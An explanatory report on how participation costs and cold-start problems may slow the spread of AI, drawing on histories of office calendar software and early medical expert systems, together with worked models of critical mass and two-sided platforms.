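# Participation costs and cold-start problems as brakes on the spread of AI

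## What it takes for a workable technology to be used

Some technologies become useful only once a number of separate people or organisations have joined, and these often spread slowly, or not at all, even when they work. One obstacle is participation costs, which are everything a party gives up by taking part, from hours of data entry to control over its own affairs. Another is the cold-start problem, the difficulty of launching a system whose value depends on users or data it does not yet have. Both obstacles are older than modern AI, and both may affect how fast AI spreads.

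Two tasks that AI can do in 2026 show how needing other people's participation can slow its use. The treasurer of a small choir wants a program that tracks who has paid this year's subscription and drafts reminders to the rest. She describes it to a coding tool, tries the result, asks for two changes and has it by the evening, without needing anyone's agreement. Eight furniture workshops want to buy plywood together because mills charge less for a full lorry. They need a supplier, a price and a delivery date that all eight can accept. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps on someone's behalf using software and websites, can do the searching. If twenty mills each publish prices for thirty possible dates, there are 600 offers, and testing each one against the limits of eight firms takes 4,800 comparisons, which a computer can do almost instantly. But the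 agent cannot begin until each workshop has told it how many sheets it wants, the most it will pay and on which days somebody can unload a lorry.

The choir program is single-party automation, meaning that one person or firm can adopt it and benefit from it alone. The joint purchase is multi-party automation, which works only if several independent people or organisations take part. A company of 400 people that installs software to check its invoices is a single party, because one management decides and the gain goes to one company. The workshops are independent because they have eight owners, none of whom can instruct the others.

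How many have to join varies from case to case, and perhaps six workshops would still fill the lorry. If all eight are necessary, though, small doubts about each one add up quickly. If each owner has a 90% chance of replying, whatever the others do, the chance that all eight reply is 0.9^8, or about 43%. At 80% each, it is about 17%. In practice owners watch one another, so this calculation is only a starting point. Whether they draw each other in or put each other off is a question of critical mass, the share of potential users above which a network grows by itself and below which it shrinks.

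The workshops must supply structured input, which is information in a fixed form that a system can process, such as a filled-in field, a ranking, or a product feed (the file in which a shop lists its goods, prices and stock). An example is "40 sheets, at most £38 each, any weekday from 3 to 14 March". "We could probably use some in the spring if the price is right" is not structured input, and even a program that interprets it perfectly cannot work out from it what price is right. The owner may not know either, or may prefer not to say because the other seven workshops are competitors.

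A platform is a service that lets separate groups of users deal with one another, as a marketplace website does for buyers and sellers. A network effect exists when a product becomes more valuable to each user as the number of other users grows; the telephone is the usual example. In a matching market, such as those for jobs, school places or marriage, price alone does not determine who gets what, because each side also has to choose the other.

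### From invention to use

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes developing a technology from putting it to use. They use "invention" for the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, and "innovation" for the development of products that people and businesses can use. Adoption is the decision to use such a product. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through an economy, both in how many use it and in how much they use it for. In his slides on the essay for a World Bank conference, Narayanan divided diffusion into early adoption and adaptation, which, with invention and innovation, makes four stages.

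| Stage | Narayanan's example | How to measure it | Some of what slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Product innovation | An AI code editor | Uplift studies, which test how much a tool improves people's work | The gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
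| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Narayanan thinks adaptation takes longest. In a 2025 conversation with the publisher Tim O'Reilly, he said that individual users have to adjust, and so do whole industries and sometimes the law.

The choir treasurer fits the early-adoption row almost exactly. The workshops have more to do, since each must decide to adopt and then all eight must change how they buy at roughly the same time. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), writing that structural, organisational and legal changes "often require collective action". They think users' habits change slowly but predictably, whereas solutions to coordination problems are much harder to forecast. Their example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century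 technology although everyone can see the harm the delay causes.

Slow adaptation is not always a participation problem. Narayanan's favourite historical case is the electrification of factories, which brought little advantage until owners stopped treating electricity as a substitute for the central steam engine and gave small machines their own power. That was hard to work out, but an owner who had done so could rebuild the factory without asking other factories to do the same. Air traffic control has also been slow to adapt, but it is a participation problem because an airline cannot modernise it by itself.

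Participation costs and cold-start problems therefore arise mainly in the last two stages, adoption and adaptation. Cold-start problems also affect product innovation. Narayanan argues that AI now has to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades, and a product that improves only through use cannot become good before people use it.

A company can put a new model in front of hundreds of millions of people overnight, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "deployment is not diffusion" and that what matters is how many people use the model, for how long and for what. They object to a popular chart that compares ChatGPT's early growth with that of Facebook, Instagram and Twitter. Social networks depend on network effects, so they typically grow much more slowly than an app like ChatGPT, which is useful to a single person from day one. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor find Instagram's 2010 launch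 more impressive than ChatGPT's because it grew so fast while needing other users. A product that needs many participants therefore doesn't always launch slowly.

### When use becomes transformative

Writers on AI use the word "transformative" in more than one sense. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone used it for AI that could lead to practically irreversible change across all of society. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) defines it by ability, as algorithms that allow unaided machines to do every economically valuable task better than humans and thereby, "if implemented", to automate human labour fully. Because of the condition "if implemented", a machine could meet this definition without anyone using it, so the definition does not capture a delay between ability and use. This report is better served by the concept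 of transformative deployment, which means use of AI wide and deep enough to change economic growth or the way most work is done.

Forecasters have concrete measures for this. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and members of the public to predict several figures for the United States in 2030 and 2050. Among them were:

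- annual growth of gross domestic product (GDP)
- growth of total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital
- the labour-force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one
- the share of wealth that the richest tenth of households hold

The median forecast in every group was GDP growth of 2.5% a year, slightly above the 2.0% that government agencies and private forecasters typically expect over the medium run. Asked to assume rapid progress, with AI surpassing humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the experts forecast growth of around 4% and expected labour-force participation to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of that fall to AI.

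Some economists consider "explosive growth", meaning growth well above anything in recent history. *The Economics of p(doom)* includes a scenario in which output grows 20–30% a year. The economist Matt Clancy, quoted by the American Enterprise Institute in *Transformative growth with AI is likely, explosive growth is science fiction*, calculated that ten years of growth at 20% would equal about ninety years at the usual 2%. An economy doubles in 35 years at 2% growth, in about 18 at 4%, and in less than four at 20%. There is no agreed growth rate at which transformation begins, so a claim that something "delays transformative AI" can be plausible for one of these rates and empty for another.

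GDP is also an imperfect measure. As summarised in Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* (2025), Diane Coyle and John Poquiz argue that it misses free digital goods and improvements in the quality of personalised services. Changes in how people work may therefore be visible before changes in GDP growth.

Karger and colleagues told their survey respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely it had been adopted, and that regulation, social norms or trouble with integration could hold back its use. They then separated the experts' disagreement about how fast AI will progress from their disagreement about what very capable AI would do to the economy. For the long-run outcomes, the second disagreement was larger. Experts who agree about AI's capabilities can still disagree widely about its economic effects, and the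 need for many participants is one possible reason among several.

### Other things that slow AI down

One way to distinguish participation costs from other obstacles is to imagine that all the other parties have already joined and will stay. Any obstacle that remains is not a participation cost.

An unreliable model can fail even when everyone takes part. If all eight workshops send in their limits, the agent may still order the wrong thickness of plywood. Narayanan distinguishes what a model can do from what it does dependably, and adds that tests may measure the wrong thing. A model can pass the bar exam, for example, but lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions.

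Regulation can delay a use of AI even when that use involves very few people. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years because of rules and safety risks. They also list professional norms, organisational inertia and political pushback as bottlenecks, and expect human and organisational change to determine the pace more than progress in capabilities does.

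Lack of skill slows adoption even when people can use a technology without persuading anyone else to use it. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, went largely unused for most of a year after their release, until OpenAI added an automatic switch that chose the model for the user. The switch removed much of the need to know when to use the thinking models.

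The fixed cost of fitting an AI system to one firm is easy to mistake for a participation cost. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* illustrates this fixed cost with computer vision, software that interprets images, in a small bakery whose staff check their ingredients by eye. Checking food quality makes up about 6% of a baker's tasks. With five bakers on $48,000 a year each, a machine that took over the checking would save 0.06 × 5 × $48,000, or about $14,000 a year, far less than such a system would cost. A large industrial bakery would save enough to justify the system. The paper uses the term "minimum viable scale" for the size at which the average cost of the system equals the average cost of the labour. Each baker's checking is worth $2,880 a year, so a system that cost, say, $100,000 a year would need 35 bakers to pay for itself.

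The remedy in the Brookings analysis, spreading a fixed cost over many customers, can look like a network effect, but it doesn't require other participants. At the costs of the time, the analysis found automation worthwhile for only 23% of the work that computer vision could do, measured by pay. If suppliers sold one system across a whole industry at competitive prices, the figure rose to as much as 88%. These numbers use 2022 wages and the vision systems of that period, so they are a poor guide to costs in 2026, but the logic of spreading a fixed cost does not depend on them. The bakery wants other customers only because they lower its price. A rich enough bakery could pay for the whole system and get the full benefit even if every other bakery still checked flour by hand. A rich workshop could not get the plywood deal so simply, because the deal depends on information that seven other owners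 have. It could pay them to answer, or buy them out and become the only party.

Economists have a related explanation for delayed gains. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computing, can require large investments in reorganisation and other intangible assets before any gain appears in the statistics. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson called this the productivity J-curve, and *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) includes it among the main economic accounts of highly capable AI. A firm can face this delay even if it needs cooperation only from its own employees.

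These brakes overlap. An unreliable agent gives each workshop another reason not to join, because someone has to check its orders. A privacy law can make sharing data more expensive. Connecting a firm's software to an outside system is a last-mile cost if the firm benefits regardless of what others do, and a participation cost if it benefits only once others do the same. So when a project with many parties stalls, that alone doesn't show that the number of parties was the cause.

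### The open question

Economists disagree about how much AI will help here. Agrawal and colleagues summarise the work of Shahidi and others on a "Coasean singularity", a moment when AI agents would bring the costs of dealing with other parties close to zero. Eight workshops would then reach agreement about as easily as one treasurer gets her program. The name refers to Ronald Coase, who explained that firms exist because doing business through the market is costly. In the same volume, Ben Jones argues that even unlimited AI intelligence would be held back by the need for physical experiments, regulatory approval and adoption by humans.

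To tell whether the need for many participants slows the spread of AI, researchers need cases in which the technology worked and other obstacles were weak. To tell how much it slows the spread, they need to estimate when the parties would have started without participation costs, which nobody can observe directly. The question of which uses are slowed is partly about their economic importance. Multi-party uses could be a small part of what AI can do and still hold much of the economic value, or they could be numerous and hardly matter to growth.

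## Participation costs: who does the work and who gets the benefit

Office calendars are a useful case for studying participation costs because people had the software for years and ignored it. By the early 1980s, many organisations had calendar programs that could search several people's diaries for a free hour. Managers and their secretaries kept diaries in them, but most other staff didn't, and people went on arranging meetings the old way. About ten years later, at two companies much like those that had ignored the software, nearly everybody kept an online calendar, though senior management had not ordered it.

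### What joining costs

A person who joins a shared system can face six burdens: learning, entry, upkeep, integration, disclosure and loss of control. Most examples here come from Jonathan Grudin, a computer scientist who studied office software at the University of California, Irvine and at Microsoft.

Learning how a system works takes time. Grudin (1988), in *Why CSCW Applications Fail*, cites two researchers who attributed the rejection of The Coordinator, an early program for group work, largely to the effort of learning it.

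Entry is the work of putting information into a system. When Boeing moved its staff to a new calendar program in the late 1990s, the team in charge thought conversion software was too expensive and expected people to retype their appointments. An engineer could do that in a few minutes, but executive secretaries, whose bosses had bookings months ahead, faced days of typing. Grudin's *Managerial Use and Emerging Norms* recounts that their protests made the team reconsider. The switch was also meant to end an integration cost, the cost of connecting one system to another. Boeing had seven calendar programs that did not work together, each with a thousand or more registered users.

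Users have to keep entering data for as long as they use a system. Scheduling software treats a blank afternoon as free, so a calendar that was accurate on Monday can cause a scheduling conflict by Wednesday if nobody updates it. Project-management software takes even more work, because staff have to record what they decided in meetings and by phone as well as what they handled in the program.

Disclosure means letting others see things you would otherwise keep to yourself. Leysia Palen and Grudin, in *Discretionary Adoption of Group Support Software*, describe a scheduler from around 1990 in which users gave each meeting a priority that colleagues could see. It did well in controlled experiments, but in real offices people hesitated to use the priorities because ranking a colleague's meeting low could easily cause offense.

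Loss of control is a subtler burden. One executive secretary at Boeing was trying to stamp out emailed meeting invitations, though the secretaries and assistants of less senior managers loved them. The invitations let her boss accept a meeting with one click before she could warn against it, and cancelling afterwards was more awkward than declining.

Better software can reduce the time spent on learning, data entry, upkeep and integration. It does much less to resolve concerns about disclosure and control, since a colleague who resents a low ranking will still resent it even if it took less time to enter.

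### Why software for groups failed

Grudin's 1988 paper is about software that supports people working together, known as computer-supported cooperative work, or CSCW. Companies had spent years on several kinds of it with poor results. More than fifty software firms had entered the market for programs that let people question a database in ordinary English. These projects used 1,000 developers and hundreds of millions of dollars, and none had made a profit by 1985. Grudin acknowledged that some of these products had serious technical weaknesses, but he thought they also shared a problem that better engineering alone would not fix: the people who had to do extra work were often not the people who benefited.

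Voice notes attached to a document save time for the person who records them, because speaking is faster than typing. The recipient can't skim them, has to listen to each one in full to be sure of missing nothing important, and must then type in any changes the speaker suggested. Grudin thought voice messages could work where people send and receive them about equally. But editing is rarely so balanced, and he noted that managers were the most likely to enjoy dictating comments.

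Project-management software gives managers an overview using data that staff supply. Grudin describes one such system in which an employee reported a priority problem and then began to receive automatic requests for progress reports, which would be forwarded to the chief executive. Employees soon stopped reporting priority problems. The system flagged this to an administrator, who complained, so the employees wrote small programs that occasionally opened files and changed their dates. This got past the automatic monitor, and the company eventually withdrew the system.

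Grudin argues that companies kept building group software that failed because the managers who approved it judged it by what they themselves would like. This works fairly well for a word processor, whose users all want much the same from it. With group software, a manager can correctly see how it would benefit other managers but miss the work it would create for everyone else. Developers also learned little from failures, because they could test one person with a spreadsheet in a laboratory in an hour, while a group's habits and politics take weeks to emerge.

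A company could order everyone to take part, and it often does for an expensive system such as stock control, hiring, retraining or dismissing people to make the system work. Grudin's later article *Groupware and Social Dynamics* describes a company-wide voice messaging system that failed at first because too few people used it, and succeeded after top management removed the receptionists who had been taking messages. Few managers would go to that trouble for a calendar program. A company acts as a single party when management decides for everyone, but with cheap software it tends to leave the decision to each employee, and so behaves like many parties.

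Grudin's paper analyzes cases, some of which he heard about from colleagues, so it explains how unequal costs can make a product fail but doesn't measure how often they do. His evidence on calendars came mainly from Susan Ehrlich's research at a company that had developed one of the early programs, where only about one in four of the ordinary staff used the electronic calendar. But Palen and Grudin add that the company's network did not connect all its employees closely enough for the software to reach them, so the extra work was not the only obstacle.

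### A scheduler that saves an hour

Suppose one person organises all the meetings for a group of eight, and a scheduling program saves that person 60 minutes a week. The program works only if the other seven keep online calendars, which they would not otherwise do. Whether the group saves time overall depends on how long that takes them.

| Time each colleague spends per week | Organiser | Each colleague | Whole group | Each person over eight weeks, if they take turns organising |
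|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | +60 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| 5 minutes | +60 | −5 | +25 | +25 |

If each of the seven colleagues spends ten minutes, they spend 70 minutes in total to save the organiser 60, so the system is not worth using. Taking turns as organiser would share the work more fairly but would not solve the problem. Over eight weeks, each person would save 60 minutes once and spend ten minutes seven times, ending up ten minutes worse off. To be worthwhile, the program must take less of the colleagues' time or save the organiser more. With a 60-minute saving, it breaks even at 60/7, or about 8.6, minutes per colleague.

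If each of the seven colleagues spends five minutes a week keeping a calendar up to date, the group gains 25 minutes overall, but every colleague still loses time. The problem is now that the organiser gets the benefit while the colleagues do the work, and taking turns as organiser solves it. So would a favour from the organiser worth five minutes to each colleague, which would use up 35 of the 60 minutes saved. Without some such arrangement, the colleagues have good reason to stop updating their calendars, and the organiser's saving lasts only as long as enough of them continue.

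The sum counts everybody's minutes as equally valuable. If the organiser is a vice president whose time the company values at twice the usual rate, even the ten-minute version has a net gain of 120 − 70 = 50. Grudin raises the same question with a harsher example, in which every member gives an hour a week to save one person an hour. A company might reasonably accept that trade for a senior enough person, but the colleagues would still be doing unrewarded work.

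His preferred remedy was to make sure everybody benefits directly, by adding features for the people who do the extra work and cutting that work to a minimum. Something like this happened to calendars in the 1990s.

### How calendars caught on

In 1994 and 1995, Palen and Grudin studied two companies where they had heard that online scheduling was common. Palen worked for three months as an intern in a Microsoft development division, where she observed how people arranged meetings and interviewed five of them. They then held 12 interviews at Sun Microsystems, which made computer workstations. Finally, they emailed a 20-question survey to about 3,000 employees at each company. Roughly 30% replied at Microsoft and 50% at Sun.

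Palen and Grudin put adoption of the calendar program at 75% or more at both Sun and Microsoft. They based this on how many colleagues each respondent said used the program, because people who didn't use it were probably less likely to answer the survey. At Sun, 81% of respondents said they recorded at least three-quarters of their appointments, as did 75% at Microsoft.

Infrastructure is part of the explanation. In the 1980s, a large technology company might have had a mainframe, several divisional minicomputers and small clusters of PCs, with no email system connecting them all. By the mid-1990s, nearly everybody at Microsoft and Sun had a networked computer with the same calendar program as their colleagues, technical staff maintained it, and people could count on one another to read email.

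The programs had also gained features useful to someone working alone. Of the Microsoft developers who responded, 93% considered automatic meeting reminders important, compared with 60% of administrative assistants, who were already keeping track of the time. The calendar was the only way to book a conference room at Microsoft, and 57% of respondents gave that as a reason for starting to use it. In the scheduler example, a reminder worth six minutes a week to each colleague turns a loss of five minutes into a gain of one, even if nobody else keeps a calendar.

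Peer pressure also did much to spread the calendar software. About half of the respondents at Sun and 59% at Microsoft felt at least some. It came mostly from immediate colleagues (70% at Microsoft, 51% at Sun) and less often from management (25% at Microsoft, 29% at Sun). The software added to this pressure, because emailed invitations that users could drop straight into their calendars reminded everyone else of what they were missing. At Microsoft, 74% of respondents and 88% of student interns said these emails had played a part in their decision to start using the software. In many groups, developers adopted it first and then pressed their managers to follow.

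Sharing calendar details caused fewer problems than people feared. By default, Sun's program showed everyone the full contents of a calendar, while Microsoft's showed only whether a time was free or busy. More than 80% of users at each company kept the default. Boeing employees who had never used online calendars worried that bosses who could see the details would start to micromanage. But about 90% of Boeing's staff had fully open calendars, according to Grudin, and he found little sign of abuse, since a manager who misused the information would soon stop getting it. Executives, however, kept their calendars closed.

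Palen and Grudin chose companies with high use, both of which made their own calendar software, and relied on people's memories of why they had started, so their study cannot show which causes of adoption mattered most. Management had not ordered people to use calendars, but it had paid to make the same program available to everyone. Except for very large meetings, people at Sun still rarely let the computer pick a time, the feature that had failed in the 1980s. They looked at each other's calendars and emailed a suggested time. Of the seventeen people interviewed, only a Sun marketer did not use an online calendar. She had given it up, and many of her meetings were with people outside the company, whom the software could not reach.

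### Why people avoid filling in forms

People often withhold the structured input a system needs, even when the system would help them. In *Formality Considered Harmful*, Frank Shipman and Catherine Marshall drew on their experience designing interactive systems and working with their users. They traced several unexpected difficulties to users who were unwilling or unable to make structure, content or procedures explicit, and who rejected or worked around systems that required it.

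It is easy to understand why people are unwilling to state something explicitly when doing so has consequences. Grudin describes a management group that considered software for recording issues, arguments for and against, and decisions. The record might have helped the group review its choices, but the manager wanted the group to project a strong sense of consensus. A permanent list of who had opposed what would have undermined that impression, so the group abandoned the plan.

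A less obvious problem is that people are sometimes unable to give a system the information it needs. A secretary often knows which blank spaces in a manager's diary are really free, but the manager might struggle to write that knowledge down as a rule, because the answer depends on who is asking and what else is going on that week. A calendar offers only "free" or "busy", and neither is quite true. Ehrlich found that one unauthorised booking in an apparently open hour could be enough to make a manager reject the whole system. Likewise, a workshop owner who does not yet know the most he would pay for plywood can leave the price box empty or invent a number, which other people will then use in their plans.

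Sometimes the obstacle is just an extra step at the wrong point in a task. At Sun, people liked receiving invitations they could drop into their calendars, but only 26% regularly sent them. One respondent loved getting the attachments but had never worked out how to send them. Some senders typed out the whole invitation by hand in the right format, which took longer than attaching the ready-made one, so laziness hardly explains their choice.

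### Two medical programs that doctors did not use

With calendars, one person does the typing and another gets most of the benefit. With a medical advice program, the doctor who enters the data also receives the advice, yet neither MYCIN nor INTERNIST-1 went into routine use. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s, advised on antibiotics for infections. INTERNIST-1, from the University of Pittsburgh, suggested diagnoses across all of internal medicine.

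*Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* explains why MYCIN's builders chose not to test it in the clinic. They considered its decisions excellent and could have run the test with little further work, but they expected doctors to reject it. A doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a series of questions, many of which asked for laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. The builders estimated that a consultation could have taken 30 minutes to an hour when the shared research machine was busy, including time spent waiting between questions.

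The builders of MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on antibiotics, gave several reasons for not putting it into everyday use. Most doctors seemed satisfied with their own choice of antibiotics, so few would have thought the program worth the effort. Two of the project's medical experts were leaving Stanford, money for extending the program was hard to find, and the builders had become more interested in a new design. Computers were available, but the research machine could not give doctors a reliable service, and the team lacked the resources to link it to the laboratory's machines. The builders did not list legal liability, though it might have become an obstacle if they had got as far as offering MYCIN to doctors for everyday use.

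The team's next program, ONCOCIN, is the closest thing to a test of the explanation. It helped doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic manage chemotherapy for patients in experimental treatment plans, and went into limited use in May 1981. Doctors needed half an hour of training and spent 5 to 7 minutes at the terminal, which replaced filling in a form by hand. At first the program interrupted data entry to demand extra information, which annoyed doctors, so the developers moved those questions to a later part of the form and made them optional. They also added a printed progress note, which saved doctors from dictating one and immediately made the program more attractive. ONCOCIN had advantages besides speed, including a data manager on hand to help and treatment rules that were already on paper, so its reception does not isolate the effect of data entry. But doctors did use a program from the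 same laboratory when it took over work they already had to do.

INTERNIST-1 fits the explanation less well. In *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) tested it on 19 difficult published cases, chosen so that the program already covered all 43 major diagnoses. It got 25 right, compared with 28 for the hospital doctors who had treated the patients and 35 for the experts who discussed the cases in print. That was a remarkable result for 1982, but Miller and colleagues concluded that the program was not yet reliable enough for clinical use.

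INTERNIST-1 was slow and hard to access. According to Miller (2010), *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference*, a typical case took 60 to 90 minutes of a doctor's time, including translating the patient's record into the program's vocabulary, entering the findings and waiting while the program worked. In one sample case, the user entered 50 findings that were present and 15 that were absent before the program asked its first question. The vocabulary could not represent time, so the order in which symptoms had appeared was lost. Only people with an account on a grant-funded research computer at Stanford could run the program directly, so most doctors never had to decide whether it was worth the time.

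The Pittsburgh group later rebuilt it as Quick Medical Reference, which ran on a personal computer and gave useful answers within seconds or a few minutes. A company began selling it in the early 1990s, but sales eventually faltered. Miller hypothesizes that buyers did not get enough training. At tutorials for the American College of Physicians, he had found that even very capable doctors could not use the program productively after an hour's lecture. They had to work through problems of their own with an experienced user beside them.

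## Critical mass: why a useful network can fail to start

Grudin blamed the failure of shared software largely on an unfair split, in which some people do extra work and others benefit. In a 1990 reply whose title also began *Why CSCW Applications Fail*, M. Lynne Markus and Terry Connolly showed that a shared tool can fail even when the work is split fairly, because each person's benefit depends on the others joining.

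Suppose eight colleagues could each keep an online calendar. Keeping it accurate takes five minutes a week, and everyone saves two minutes a week for each colleague whose free hours they can look up. If all eight take part, each saves 14 minutes and ends the week nine minutes ahead. Anyone who starts alone loses five minutes, and someone with two colleagues taking part still loses one. A person comes out ahead only if at least three others take part, so until four people are keeping calendars at once, each of them has a reason to stop. Taking turns as organiser, which fixed the unequal version, doesn't help here because the shares are already equal.

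### From telephones to crowds

Economists had already encountered this problem in the telephone business. In 1974, Jeffrey Rohlfs of Bell Laboratories published a theory of demand for services with network effects, with video calling as his main example. Richard Schmalensee (2011), in *Jeffrey Rohlfs' 1974 Model of Facebook*, argued that the theory suits websites that people can join and leave freely.

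Rohlfs looked for stable groups of subscribers, where at a given price everyone inside wants to stay and everyone outside wants to stay out. There are usually several such groups. Suppose each person wants the service if at least three of their five main contacts have it. Then a town where nobody subscribes will stay that way, and so will a town where everybody does, even if price and tastes are the same in both.

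In his simplest version, people differ in what they would pay if everyone subscribed, with the amounts running evenly from 0 to 100. They will pay only half as much if half the population subscribes, and so on in proportion. Once the keenest fraction f has joined, the least keen member would pay 100(1 − f) for a full network and f × 100(1 − f) for the network as it is. The group holds together when that amount equals the price:

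100f(1 − f) = price

At a price of 16 this has two solutions, f = 20% and f = 80%. The lower one is the critical mass. Below 20% the service shrinks to nothing, and above it the service grows to 80%. The left-hand side never exceeds 25, so at a price of 26 no group of users is stable, even though 74% of people would pay 26 for a network that included everyone. The other 26% drop out, which makes the service worth less to those who remain, so some of them leave too, and so on until nobody is left.

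Rohlfs distinguished a service's viability from its start-up problem. A service is viable if some group of subscribers would stay and cover its costs. The start-up problem is how to get from no subscribers to that group, and a viable service can fail because nobody solves it.

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter applied similar reasoning to riots, strikes, votes and new inventions. He defined a person's threshold as the share of the group who must act before that person will. Imagine 100 people in a square. One will riot unprompted, one will riot after seeing one other person do it, one after seeing two, and so on up to 99. The first breaks a window, the second joins in, and soon all 100 are rioting. If the person who needs to see one rioter is replaced by someone who needs to see two, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody follows.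 The crowds differ by only one person, yet a newspaper would describe the first as a mob and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker. Macy and Evtushenko, in *Threshold Models Revised*, credit Granovetter with turning attention from a group's average interest in acting to how that interest varies among its members.

In both theories people respond to the numbers they see now. Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro, in a 1985 article on network effects, looked instead at what buyers expect. Someone who buys a fax machine will own it for years, so they care how many others will own one later. In their approach, an outcome can last only if the network turns out to be as large as buyers expected.

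### When two kinds of users need each other

Many networks join different kinds of people, such as shoppers and shops. According to a 2017 article in the policy magazine *Regulation*, most network effects run between different kinds of customers. At any moment, some of YouTube's early users were uploading videos and others were watching them, even though they all seemed to be the same kind of user.

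A platform that connects two groups faces a chicken-and-egg problem, since neither group will join until the other has. Bernard Caillaud and Bruno Jullien used the phrase in the title of a 2003 paper on competing matchmakers. In their analysis, a newcomer can "divide and conquer" by paying one side to join and recovering the money from the other. In *Failure to Launch*, Evans and Schmalensee (2010) studied platforms that people can leave easily. Under weak assumptions about how people adjust, they found that such a platform must attract enough members of both sides to launch successfully, so extra members on one side cannot make up for too few on the other.

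*Critical Mass and Mature Equilibria for Two-Sided Platforms* (Adriaan ten Kate and Gunnar Niels, 2024) works out how strongly the two sides of a platform must attract each other for a critical mass to exist. It measures attraction as the percentage rise in demand on one side that follows a 1% rise in numbers on the other. If 1% more sellers bring 3% more buyers, and 1% more buyers bring 0.5% more sellers, the combined effect is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. A critical mass exists only if this figure is above 1 and the attraction is mutual. Readers attract advertisers to a newspaper, but advertisements tend to put readers off, so the newspaper has no critical mass to reach and can gather readers first and sell advertising later.

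### A network of firms, period by period

In a simple model, a thousand firms can exchange delivery records through one system. Taking part costs each firm between 20 and 100 units per period, with costs spread evenly across that range. The benefit to a member is 150x, where x is the share of firms that have joined. At the start of each period, every firm looks at the current share and takes part if the benefit at least covers its cost.

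When the share is x, firms with costs up to 150x take part. The range of costs is 80 units wide, and these firms occupy the first 150x − 20 units of it, so

next share = (150x − 20)/80

with 0 as the lowest possible value and 1 as the highest. Granovetter's rule for crowds has the same form. The network stands still when the next share equals the present one, which gives 80x = 150x − 20, or x = 20/70, about 28.6%. That is the threshold.

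| Period | Starting at 25% | Starting at 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 35.0% |
| 1 | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| 2 | 16.0% | 51.2% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 70.9% |
| 4 | 0% | 100% |

The two networks start ten percentage points apart, but one grows to include every firm and the other loses all its members. The distance from the threshold grows by a factor of 150/80, or 1.875, each period, so a small shortfall soon becomes a large one. With full membership, the average firm pays 60 and receives 150, and even the firm with the highest cost gains 50. The firms in the collapsing network would have gained just as much if they had all joined.

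Changing one thing at a time shows what moves the threshold.

| Change | Next share | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | (150x − 20)/80 | 28.6% |
| Every firm's cost halves | (150x − 10)/40 | 9.1% |
| The system is worth 10 to a lone user | (150x − 10)/80 | 14.3% |
| The system is worth 20 to a lone user | 150x/80 | None |

Halving the costs cuts the threshold by two-thirds, from about 286 firms to 91, but does not remove it. Even if costs fell by 90%, to between 2 and 10, the threshold would be 1.4%, or about 14 firms, because the firm with the lowest cost would still lose 2 units by joining an empty network. At the original costs, a benefit of 20 that doesn't depend on other users would cover the lowest cost, so a firm with that cost could join first. If that benefit is 24, 5% of firms join an empty network, and membership then grows to 14%, 32%, 65% and 100%.

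Lower participation costs therefore shrink the cold-start problem, and a benefit to lone users can eliminate it. Once costs have halved, a lone-user benefit of 10 is enough to do so. A very low threshold may not be an obstacle in practice, since among a thousand firms there may well be 14 willing to lose a few units for one period out of curiosity.

The same rule can describe a two-sided platform, where the outcome can depend on which side reacts first. Suppose buyers and sellers each have costs spread evenly from 20 to 100, and each side's benefit is 150 times the share of the other side that has joined. At the start, 60% of buyers and 10% of sellers have signed up. If the sellers react first, their benefit is 90, so 87.5% of them join, and then every buyer wants to join too. If the buyers react first, their benefit is only 15, so they all leave, and the sellers soon leave as well.

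Evans and Schmalensee define critical mass as a line separating the combinations of buyers and sellers that lead to growth from those that lead to collapse. Ten Kate and Niels accept that such a line exists, but object that finding it requires knowing how strongly and quickly each side responds, which cannot be worked out from the demand figures. They prefer to reserve the term for the single combination at which both sides would stay the same size, but any small change would start them growing or shrinking. In the example, that is 28.6% of each side.

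### How to get past the threshold

The most direct method is to pay the first members. The 300 firms with the lowest costs each pay between 20 and 44 units, so covering their costs for one period takes 300 × 32 = 9,600 units. Membership is then 30%, just above the threshold, and grows without further payment until the firms together gain 90,000 units a period. A sponsor who stopped at 280 firms would spend about 8,700 units and lose all of it. Rohlfs warned that "[h]alf measures are worse than useless" when he discussed giving a service away for a limited time.

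He also considered a low introductory price that rises as subscribers arrive. In his simple model, no subscriber has a reason to leave if the price never rises faster, in percentage terms, than the number of subscribers. Managers also don't have to guess who is keenest, because the keenest people sign up on their own. Ten Kate and Niels describe low early prices as lowering the critical mass to the platform's size. Somebody has to bear the early losses. Eli Noam, who has written about telecommunications pricing, lists three options: government subsidies, regulated prices below cost, and a company that takes losses now and profits later. He sees a problem with the last option when competitors can enter freely, and the company does need later profits to recover its early losses.

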